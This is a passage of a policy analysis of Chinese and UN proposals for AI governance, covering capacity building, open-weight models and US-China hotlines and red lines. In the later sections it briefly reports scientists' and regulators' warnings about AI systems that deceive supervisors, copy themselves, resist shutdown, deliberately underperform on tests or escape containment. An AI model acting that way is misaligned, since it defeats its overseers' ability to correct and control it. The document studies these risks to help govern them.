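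Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, wanted the meeting to be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. He also spoke of "transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Others besides Chinese leaders therefore also apply the term to AI itself.

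The written submissions were more sharply divided, with governments the only group to put capacity building first and most other groups putting safety first. This fits the earlier argument that countries with few doctors and poor services lose more by waiting for AI. It also complicates the case for making the UN the home of AI safety. A body in which every government has an equal voice will give most of its attention to what most governments want, and in Geneva that was help with using AI. This suits scholars who want the UN at the centre for the sake of fairness, but those who want it there to prevent catastrophe would still need to persuade governments to put safety first.

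### What the UN cannot make anyone do

Critics of a UN-centred system can point out that the new bodies have no inspectors and no penalties. Gui's own evidence supports them. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, took part in its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, yet fewer than a quarter of the signatories had worked with the agency on tools to implement it. The Shanghai Academy and its partners present a similar number as an achievement, citing the more than 50 countries that participate actively in UNESCO's framework.

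Gui replies that binding law should set the basic duties and voluntary rules should fill in the detail. Han and colleagues want timetables for keeping promises and stronger supervision to make sure states and companies keep them. Either would help, but states would first have to agree to the binding duties. The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on all members, and the United States and China each have a veto there.

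Voluntary clubs do not necessarily do better, because weak commitments are a problem in small groups too. Gui says that the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, lost members because it had too little effect.

A more specific weakness of universal bodies is that they are slow. If all 193 members have to accept a text, and each is 99% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all accept is only 14%. Two reluctant powers, each 60% likely to accept, would both accept 36% of the time. Real states follow one another, so the odds at the UN are better than this, but they often improve because negotiators remove whatever somebody dislikes. Baerbock answered that nobody needs to wait for 193 signatures, because coalitions from several regions can act first, as they have on climate change and human rights. This is sensible and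 close to Gui's view, but it means that coalitions would use the UN to report and recruit while making their decisions elsewhere.

The hardest objection is that the United States refuses to put the UN at the centre. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. Most of the scholars answer with measures that would work outside the UN. Gui suggests that the great powers begin with narrow, informal steps to build trust, then share information and try a joint warning system. The Shanghai Academy and its partners want emergency contacts between major powers. Feng and colleagues offer no quick remedy and say that the rules cannot spread unless the key powers agree.

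The American and Chinese positions differ less in practice than in tone. Washington openly rejects central control, while the Chinese documents endorse a UN institution but attach a principle of sovereignty that would let each government refuse its requests. A proposal for UN inspectors would test how much the positions differ, because China would have to say whether its support extends to inspections.

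### A few developers or everyone?

Economists have reason to prefer small groups, because each member gets a larger share of what the group achieves and can see whether the others are keeping their word. If only two states train the most capable models, an agreement between them seems the most direct way to supply safety.

But two states that make a deal with each other will consider only the harm to themselves. Suppose that releasing a new model early would bring each of the two states developing it a gain of 10, but would impose an expected loss on each of the world's 193 countries, including those two.

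| Expected loss per country | Joint result for the two developers | Result for all 193 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 − 0.1 = 19.9: release | 20 − 9.65 = 10.35: release |
| 1 | 20 − 2 = 18: release | 20 − 193 = −173: wait |
| 15 | 20 − 30 = −10: wait | 20 − 2,895 = −2,875: wait |

In the bottom row, the two developers would hold back for their own sakes and need only a way to trust each other. A universal body matters most in the middle row, where the developers could cooperate perfectly and still make the wrong choice for the world, because 191 other countries bear nearly all the loss. Those countries could change the outcome by paying the developers to wait. If each offered 0.1, the total would be 19.1, more than the 18 the developers would give up, and each of the 191 would still be 0.9 better off. They could also threaten to close their markets. Either way, they would have to act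 together, and each would be tempted to leave the effort to the rest. They would need an organisation to make each do its part, and the UN is the only one to which nearly all of them belong.

So the public-good argument supports using a small group to reach an agreement on frontier models, and a universal body to make sure it is strict enough. The second task matters less if the developers themselves expect to suffer from a failure. Scientists who fear human extinction put the world in the bottom row, which makes the UN less necessary to their argument than many of them assume. Scholars who stress the unequal spread of harm put it in the middle row, where the case for the UN is stronger.

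Preventing misuse of widely available models requires broad membership for a different reason, because a criminal can work from the country with the weakest oversight. If training a dangerous model becomes cheaper, more states will be able to do it, and an agreement between two will cover less of the danger each year. The founders would then have to bring in states that had no part in writing the rules. That would be easier if those states had already received the founders' safety reports and questioned them in a forum such as the Dialogue. States can ask questions there now, but nobody is obliged to answer.

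## How does helping developing countries build AI capacity bear on safety?

A government can question a laboratory's safety report only if someone on its staff can understand it, and many governments have no such person. Chinese scholars and officials want to change this through capacity building, which means helping countries get the skills, computing power, data, institutions and rules they need to use and govern AI. This help could be worth giving just because AI may improve health care and farming, but the scholars also present it as a contribution to everyone's security.

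### How help for one country could protect others

The argument is strongest for misuse, where a poorly governed state endangers others as well as itself. Zeng argued in his 2024 speech that no country can manage AI safety alone, so the ability to keep AI safe and govern it is a core part of capacity building. In the earlier example of five states, protection against misuse stood at 2, the effort of the weakest state, D. State A would have a selfish reason to pay for one more unit of effort by D, because that would raise protection to 3 for all five states, while spending the same money at home would not raise it.

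But whether the help improves safety depends on which abilities it builds. Zeng also reports that countries with more advanced AI have more frequent AI incidents, which suggests that helping countries use AI will bring more incidents along with the benefits. If a country's ministries and hospitals run 100 AI systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year, the country can expect about two serious failures a year.

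| | Systems in use | Chance of serious failure per system | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| After help with using AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| After help with using and governing AI | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

The country may well prefer the bottom row to the top one, because 1,000 systems do more good than 100. But even with better supervision, it has more failures than before. Anyone who claims that capacity building reduces risk has to show that the ability to govern AI is growing faster than its use.

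Capacity also affects who writes the rules. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University, argue that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is easy, but real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build datasets and get computing power. They cite a count of more than 4,400 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa. At a forum in Shanghai, Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said the Global South must not be a passive consumer of foreign technology or receive standards set without its voice, according to CGTN's *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table* (2026).

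Cai and Guan also warn against treating the Global South as a single bloc. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are trying to shape their own rules, while many small island states depend on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. A seminar on drafting an AI law might be much more useful to officials in Fiji than to officials in Brazil.

The last part of the argument is that exclusion makes countries less secure. Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues (2026), in a Fudan report on AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, say these countries need, for their security, to escape developed countries' control over technology and monopoly on rules. An episode in June 2026 gave some support to this worry. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, the US government put export controls on two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.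 Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from using them, and because it could not quickly check its users' nationality, it suspended access more broadly. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

A state that fears being cut off might accept any supplier without asking about safety, or refuse to sign an agreement written by those who could cut it off. Its exclusion would then be a problem for others. Computing power or a reliable supplier would relieve this fear but would not make the state better at noticing a dangerous model. None of the three arguments has much bearing on loss of control at a frontier laboratory, which depends on the few states and companies that train frontier models.

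### Using AI, governing it and testing it

A country can have a good deal of capacity to use AI but almost none to govern it or test it for danger. Using AI requires computers, data, models and skills. Governing it requires laws, regulators who can enforce them, officials who can judge a contract, and a way to report and investigate accidents. Testing whether a model could, for instance, help someone design a pathogen or evade its operators requires specialists, computing power and access to the model itself.

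China's main diplomatic success in this area is the UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. China's foreign minister put the number of co-sponsors at 143, about three-quarters of the UN's members, in his speech *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). The states resolved to narrow the AI divide and encouraged one another, especially developed countries and developing ones "in a position to do so", to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and technology on mutually agreed terms. They also asked the secretary-general to report, "within existing resources", on the challenges that developing countries face. The resolution specifies no funding and obliges no state to give anything,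 which made it easy to support.

Safety is one of the resolution's aims, since the states want to harness AI's benefits and minimise its risks. But the text mentions testing and evaluation only in a list of the stages in an AI system's life, and it excludes military AI. The "central and coordinating role" it describes for the UN is in international development cooperation, a much narrower role than the one Chinese scholars want the UN to have in governing AI.

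At a UN meeting that September, Wang introduced China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Its ten actions cover infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety. Under safety, he said China would share its policies and technical practices in testing, evaluating, certifying and regulating AI. This part of the plan bears most on catastrophe because it offers help with testing and governing AI. Wang didn't say how much China would share or by when, but for training he promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

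China appears to have followed through on the training. The first workshop, which it held with the UN Secretariat in Shanghai in September 2024, drew participants from nearly 40 countries. Ahmed Saleh of Egypt's foreign ministry counted three workshops by October 2025 and called this "remarkably fast", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). China may still have met its target of ten, because the target also included seminars, which other Chinese bodies may have held.

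According to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, another Fudan report (Yao and colleagues, 2026), the third workshop had 38 participants from 21 countries, fewer than two per country on average. The report lists its subjects as inclusive development, global governance, ethical governance, industrial applications and education, and says it included visits to research institutes and companies. Ethics and governance are useful to a regulator. The list doesn't include testing models for dangerous abilities, though a lecturer may have raised it under another heading.

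In July 2026 Xi Jinping made larger pledges at the World AI Conference. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. It will develop "application cooperation centers" with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. It will also give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

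If China spread the 5,000 places evenly over 130 countries, each would get about 38, or fewer than eight a year. That is far too few to change how a country's workers use AI, but it could be enough to staff a small regulator's office. The places would therefore do more for a country if they went to the people who will govern and test AI. Whether they do will depend on what the courses teach and whom governments send, and Xi specified neither.

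| Measure | Help with using AI | Help with governing AI | Help with testing for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Main subject | Policy exchange, national strategies | Not among the kinds of help |
| China's action plan, September 2024 | Infrastructure, industry, data, training | Offer to share regulatory practice | Offer to share testing practice |
| Workshop, October 2025 | Industry, education | Ethics, global governance | Not among the listed subjects |
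| 5,000 training places, July 2026 | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Six regional centres, July 2026 | Main purpose | Not specified | Not specified |
| MAZU for 30 countries, July 2026 | Main purpose | None | None |
| Supercomputing centre in Zimbabwe | Computing power | None | Only if trained staff use it for this |

MAZU shows how easily the two senses of "safe" can be confused. Yao and colleagues report that by April 2026 it was running in seven countries and more than 40 were using it through the cloud. Good storm warnings can save many lives, and a Chinese author can fairly count them as a contribution to *anquan*. But they use AI to protect people from storms, while the catastrophic risks in question come from AI itself. The supercomputing centre on Liu and Xu's list of Chinese public products is similar. Its machines could in principle run safety tests, but a university is more likely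 to want them for research in medicine or agriculture.

Two measures deal more directly with AI's dangers. Yao and colleagues report that ministers from China and ASEAN agreed to promote the launch of a China-ASEAN AI Safety Network, which would cover safety assessment, early warning of risks from models, detection of faked video and audio, and emergency coordination. If the ministers carry it out, this would build the region's capacity to test and govern AI. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* describes the second measure, a plan also from July 2026 for cooperation on risk management and the capacity to govern AI. A larger plan, issued the same day by the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments, deals mostly with the use of AI. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) mentions data,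 computing power, open-source development and applications among that plan's eight areas.

The UN has its own programme, a global network of centres for AI capacity building that opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance has a role in it. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that over 20 countries, including China, had joined the network. At the Shanghai conference, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged countries to recognise one another's standards for testing models. A country that cannot run a test could then rely on another country's results.

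Chinese scholars seem aware that safety is the less developed part of capacity-building. In describing China's recent practice, Yao and colleagues write mostly about models, data centres and applications. Helping the Global South identify and prevent AI risks appears mainly in their chapter on what China "should" do. They add that the effectiveness of some platforms and projects still has to be tested in operation.

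### From giving access to building together

Shen Yi, a Fudan scholar of international politics, gave the fullest argument for changing the kind of help developing countries receive in a keynote at the 2026 conference. Xiong (2026), a sympathetic commentator, reports his central idea as a move from granting countries opportunities to use AI to building capabilities jointly with them. The partners would build infrastructure, skills, data and governance together, and the local society would keep real choice and control, whereas under the old approach a rich company gives a developing country access to a finished platform. Shen thinks the infrastructure, a model of cooperation and agreed principles of governance have to be ready beforehand.

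Shen warns suppliers against exporting closed platforms, which lock recipients into their products and narrow their choices. He also warns recipients against rebuilding everything from scratch in the name of sovereignty, which wastes money and leaves them behind. He wants autonomy to rest on open cooperation, and local capacity on sharing within a region. On this view, AI is "sovereign infrastructure" that should be accessible, usable, affordable, maintainable and auditable.

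The most important of these adjectives for safety is "auditable". When patients complain about a foreign diagnostic system, a health ministry that can audit it may find the fault, demand a repair or stop using it, while a ministry that can only use it has to trust the vendor. So Shen's kind of help would build the ability to govern AI as well as use it, which cruder forms of aid don't.

His aim, though, is to prevent dependence, which leaves gaps in preventing catastrophe. He rejects model size, investment and company valuations as measures of progress, and instead proposes the efficiency of public administration, the use of AI in farming, health and education, and improvements in people's lives. A country could do well on all of these while a criminal group inside it used a downloaded model to attack a foreign power grid. Auditing a hospital's AI system would also not reveal whether the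 underlying model could help make a weapon.

Countries in a region could fill part of the gap at low cost by sharing a laboratory that tests models. If the laboratory cost 10 a year to run and its results were worth 2 a year to each country that could use them, no country would build one alone. But ten neighbours that split the bill would each pay 1 and gain 2. Each would be tempted to let the others pay, but the group could withhold the detailed results from any neighbour that didn't contribute. Cai and Guan recommend something similar when they call for mutual recognition of regional testing tools and regulatory "sandboxes", schemes in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The regional centres that Xi promised could house such a laboratory, if their hosts decided that testing was part of application.

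### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Open-weight models, whose developers publish these numbers, are the closest thing in AI to what economists call a public good. Chinese companies supply many of the most popular ones, and Xinhua reports that Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. That total is a poor measure of how many people use them, because one user or automated program may download the same model many times.

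The systems people have built with these models are better evidence. Yao and colleagues describe Sunflower, which a Ugandan team developed from Alibaba's open Qwen 3 model to handle 31 Ugandan languages. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen that runs on ordinary consumer devices. Neither team needed to train a large model from scratch. In *The Rise of "Sovereign AI" in the Global South* (2026), Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan present open-source models and local deployment as China's way of building capacity. The label "public product" usually fits only in the loose Chinese sense, but here it also fits in the economist's sense.

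Open weights can also benefit safety. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu Ying (2025), a former Chinese vice foreign minister, describes a discussion with Yoshua Bengio in Paris. She holds that openness lets people find and fix weaknesses sooner, and that the opacity of some large companies' models is more worrying. Bengio feared that bad actors would misuse open models, though he agreed that openness makes problems easier to find.

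They were talking about two kinds of *anquan*, and Fu's argument is good for accidents but weak for misuse. If an open model gives wrong medical advice, an outside researcher may find the flaw, the developer can publish a better version, and hospitals will want to switch. But a person who wants to do harm will keep the old version, which nobody can recall, and may retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

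How much testing a developer should do before release depends on whether the model's weights will be public. Suppose a year's use of a new model is worth 10 to the world, so a three-month delay for testing loses 2.5. There is a 1% chance that the model could help someone cause a disaster, and the tests would catch four out of five such models. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can shut it down at the first sign of trouble and limit the damage to 100. If the weights are public, the damage is 1,000.

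| | Release at once | Test for three months, then release if the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can withdraw the model | 10 − 1 = 9 | 7.4 − 0.2 = 7.2 |
| Anyone can download the weights | 10 − 10 = 0 | 7.4 − 2 = 5.4 |

The numbers are invented, but the preference reverses for a general reason. A developer that can withdraw a model may learn about its dangers from early use, at some risk, but one that publishes the weights has to learn about them before release. The testing must therefore take place in the laboratory that trains the model, and much of it in China. Training officials in Kampala to evaluate models will help them choose between models and notice faults, but it comes too late to stop a dangerous model that is already on thousands of computers.

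After a model's weights are released, poorer countries can still protect their networks, train police to understand AI-assisted crime, and require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what customers are buying. The spread of open weights makes these capacities to govern more urgent.

The strongest AI models stay on company servers, but the gap between them and open models has narrowed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said trailed only the best American ones. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of AI models, behind two Claude models. A high general ranking does not prove that a model can help with weapons, but it does mean that nobody should assume open models are too weak to do so.

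A better reply is that defenders need strong models too. Financial Express reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic designed for advanced cyber defence, remained available only to approved organisations after the June export controls ended. A bank in Lusaka may never be approved, but no foreign government can take an open model away from it. Openness probably helps defenders more in some fields and attackers more in others. A bank can repair a software flaw once it knows about it, but a population can't repair its immune systems, so the case against openness is stronger for biology than for hacking.

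The states behind the 2024 resolution left the question of open models unsettled, noting that they have benefits "as well as the potential risks". Wang promised to build open-source communities "in a responsible manner". Neither statement helps a developer decide which model weights to publish, which would require a threshold of danger and a way to test whether a model exceeds it.

### Dependence, markets and influence

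Critics also suspect that capacity building serves China's interests first. Chatham House sees a strategy to win over Global South countries and use their weight to set international norms for AI. Much of what Yao and colleagues count as public goods is commercial. Tencent is investing more than 150 million dollars in Saudi cloud infrastructure, a Chinese company's self-driving lorries work at the British port of Felixstowe, and AstraZeneca uses a Chinese model to report drug side effects. WAICO, the new Shanghai organisation, will serve partly as a platform for "matching supply with demand", according to Yicai Global's *China's Industrial AI Offers Path to Bridging Global Digital Divide*.

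There is nothing wrong with selling AI to poorer countries, and they may gain from a cheaper supplier. The safety question is whether a supplier competing for customers will tell them about the risks. A government that wants more sales abroad has a reason to pay for training in how to use AI, and much less reason to train foreign officials to find faults in Chinese models. That may partly explain why the programmes so far favour use, although many recipients also want training in use, as governments showed at the Geneva dialogue.

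Dependence is the more serious worry, and Chinese scholars share it. Anika Altaf, who directs the development network INCLUDE, told a Fudan audience in *Sovereignty in the AI Era* (Altaf, 2026) that a country that relies on foreign systems and data and cannot audit those systems' decisions has in effect ceded sovereignty. Yao and colleagues say China's projects should impose no exclusive clauses and avoid creating new dependency. Cai and Guan want contracts to include terms preventing lock-in. These recommendations are sensible, and a partner government could test them by asking a Chinese cloud company to agree to such terms.

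Open weights reduce this dependence considerably. Singapore's programme switched from Meta's Llama to Qwen and could presumably switch again. But the chips and data centres that models run on are harder to replace. Yao and colleagues describe Malaysia's "sovereign" AI system as running on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Malaysia may control its data but still need China for its next chips.

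Another objection is that a course on governing AI could teach officials to censor political content, which Chinese AI standards treat as a safety matter. Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, argues that China promotes cyber sovereignty, a model of digital governance largely free of international human rights law. The 2024 resolution, which China led, repeatedly requires respect for human rights, so a participating government could ask for a course that meets that standard, but a government that wants to censor won't ask.

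Reducing dependence can also make dangerous capabilities harder to control. A supplier that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user who plans an attack, but it can also cut off a whole country. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither. Shen rejects closed platforms because of their effects on recipients, but his alternative of open, jointly built systems gives up the one control that works after release. Partners who want both autonomy and safety could publish the weights of models that have passed tests for dangerous capabilities and offer the rest through servers run jointly by several countries.

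## What joint management of AI risk do they propose?

China and the United States don't trust each other enough to run a powerful model jointly, so most Chinese proposals for joint management of AI risk begin with smaller steps. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) offers the fullest set of proposals by scholars of international politics. Three of its five contributors work at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, went into more detail in September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Scientists and officials have also made proposals. The table lists the measures from least to most demanding.

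| Measure | Example | Who proposes it | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Regular official talks on a few shared risks | Scholars, both governments | The two governments |
| Shared terms and standards | One definition of "loss of control" | Scholars | Experts first, then governments |
| Information on incidents | A short form that describes an AI accident | Scholars, Chinese officials | The two governments |
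| Common tests | Agreed ways to test a model before release | Scholars, Chinese officials | A joint technical group |
| Early warning and emergency contacts | Named officials who can reach each other at once | Scholars, both governments | Agencies on each side |
| Red lines | Human control of nuclear weapons; no AI system that copies itself | Scholars for the conduct of states, scientists for AI systems | Nuclear powers; AI developers |
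| Verification | Proof that a developer has kept to a red line | Scientists | Developers and regulators |

In their 2023 statement, which Wasil and Durgin quote, the IDAIS scientists said that crossing a red line should "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies. The scholars' proposals, from dialogue to emergency contacts, include no penalty for breaking the rules.

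### Talks, terms and tests

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan said that cooperation should be reciprocal, limited to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and open to the Global South, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai added that China would not accept a passive place in reviews that the United States designs alone.

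Two governments can't warn each other about "loss of control" if one means an AI system that escapes its operators and the other means an ordinary software fault. CISS (2026) lists that term among the subjects of its February talks with Brookings, along with ways to sort AI risks into tiers. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, wants tiers that many countries could accept. His colleague Dong Ting wants each country's tools to read the other's source labels, so that officials in Washington could trace a fake video to the Chinese software that made it, and Chinese officials could do the same with American software.

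Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare how each side tests models before release, classifies risks and reports incidents. Under China's more ambitious Global AI Governance Action Plan, countries would share testing platforms, recognise one another's safety tests and exchange information about threats worldwide. When the plan came out, Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) noted that no government body had publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

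### What a hotline has to carry

The most detailed proposals address Xiao's fear that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian, who studies security at Peking University, proposes a channel for establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked, contained or spreading. He writes that it should not try to solve a crisis or settle blame. He says each side could quickly report when the incident happened, which sector it hit, how sure the sender is about the cause, any signs of fakery, and what the sender has done to contain it.

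Dong takes the Cold War hotline as her model. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up a direct link in June 1963 and used it in three later wars. She writes that it gave leaders a few hours before irreversible decisions, though it settled no major dispute. When AI-generated content inflames a crisis, she wants the governments to have the same few hours to consult before they respond in public.

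An example shows why Qi's list matters as much as Dong's hours. Suppose an AI system from one country damages another's power grid. The victim's government would put the chance that the damage was deliberate at 20% in calm times and 60% in a crisis. The other government calls to say it was an accident. A government that had attacked would also call it an accident, so the denial alone doesn't change either estimate. Suppose the caller also sends technical details that it could always supply after a real accident but could fake only one time in ten after an attack.

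| | Suspicion before the call | After a bare denial | After a denial with details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Crisis | 60% | 60% | 13% |

If the victim retaliates whenever an attack seems more likely than not, only the details can prevent retaliation in a crisis. But the caller may not have them, because of what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. Suppose a government could get the details in time after only half of all real accidents. A denial without them would then raise the victim's estimate of the chance of an attack from 60% to 73%, because an attacker is more likely than an honest caller to lack details. So a contact point needs a quick way to reach the developer, and without one it could make a crisis worse.

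The details can also give away secrets, since a record that proves an incident was an accident may reveal a system's weaknesses to a rival. Qi proposes sharing only "limited and localized" information about testing and safety. Xiao would start with designated contact points in the relevant agencies and gradually expand them into a fuller crisis system. She would use them to report flaws in AI systems as well as accidents.

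### Red lines for states and red lines for machines

Of the two kinds of red line in the table, Sun's would restrain governments. He starts from the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He proposes persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, taking it to the UN, and later extending it to other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, so he wants experts to break the process into steps and identify the dangerous ones.

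Qi explains that this work is necessary because the armed forces are building AI into many points between the sensor and the commander. A president could therefore make the final decision alone and still rely on an account of events put together by an AI system. The 2024 understanding, which covers the final decision, does not cover this use of AI.

At its fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, IDAIS issued the Shanghai Consensus, whose signatories warned that advanced AI may deceive people and escape their control. Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such dangers in the future, but this time the signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for safety assurance from frontier developers, research on AI that is safe by design, and worldwide commitments to verifiable red lines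 on what AI systems do. The signatories included the computer scientists Hinton, Bengio and Yao, as well as the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have made some of these limits more specific. Their risk framework, as Concordia AI describes it, covers systems that copy themselves, deceive their supervisors or carry out AI research without control. It sets both red lines and milder signs that should serve as early warnings. The accompanying report gives the results of testing 18 leading models against both. Xiao's technical group could compare this kind of method with American ones. The method cannot establish whether a developer has kept a promise, because an outsider would need access to the actual model, and a developer could present a different one.

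Chinese regulators have moved towards the scientists' account of the danger. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework gave more attention to loss of control, and in September 2026 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued version 3.0. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the committee wrote that whether AI's increasing ability to improve itself may exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance". It named disobedience and deception as risks of the models themselves, and covered industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests or broke out of containment. MIRI is an American advocacy group that was collecting encouraging statements, so its memo is good evidence of what the committee wrote but not of how much weight officials give the text.

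The framework is guidance within China, and these passages create no joint measure. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, came closer to proposing one in 2023 when he told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He did not say whether each government would stop only its own systems. The IDAIS scientists made a fuller proposal, in which governments would cooperate to create and keep the ability to shut systems down.

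### Fu Ying's argument about geopolitics

Fu argues that cooperation on AI safety must rise above geopolitics. She writes that people in China worry about AI safety on two levels, the harm present applications can do and the future risks that need international cooperation. She adds geopolitical interference as a third. AI is improving ever faster while relations between China and the United States have got worse, so cooperation is becoming more necessary and harder to achieve.

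Her claim about the danger goes back to 2019, when Henry Kissinger asked her for the Chinese view of AI safety. She told him that people should be able to keep AI under control if the two countries worked together with the rest of humanity, but that the machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if the two stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other. She doesn't explain how this would happen, but plausibly, governments at odds would give AI systems powers they would otherwise withhold and tell each other less about what goes wrong.

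The practical advice is less clear. Keeping safety apart from geopolitics could mean that scientists and officials keep talking regardless of disputes over chips and tariffs. But Fu's complaint that American efforts to block Chinese technology are "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" suggests that Washington must first change its policy, which would make safety cooperation depend on geopolitics after all. She also blames only the United States, though Chinese secrecy, like American sanctions, can block exchanges of safety information. The first reading is more useful, and Fu herself acted on it when she signed the Shanghai Consensus while the technology dispute continued.

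Xiao takes a middle position, asking both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks and to stop describing every advance in AI as a move in their rivalry. A government could agree to this without giving up its export controls. Although her institute takes commissions from the Foreign Ministry, she also criticises Beijing, saying it has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and has let Washington shape much of it.

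### The test between Beijing and Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China seemed to treat the talks as a pillar of the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington treated them as a channel for managing risk. The Chinese approach was therefore nearly the opposite of Fu's advice. If the talks are meant to steady relations, they are likely to suffer when relations worsen.

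In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries to date, and reported that the Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington. Official talks stopped for two years.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected a first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Hürriyet Daily News' *US,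 China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials who met in New York in September went somewhat further, discussing sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats.

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two texts side by side.

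| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| The channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and China kept its own term. The two governments probably mean the same thing, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, and in that sense the American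 text would promise warnings about machines that may not yet exist. A bigger problem is that neither version of the sentence on the channel defines an incident or specifies who must report one and how soon.

Bessent gave more detail in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and he expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Xiao had called for both in early September, but officials were already preparing their own talks by then, and her article is not evidence that scholars influenced them.

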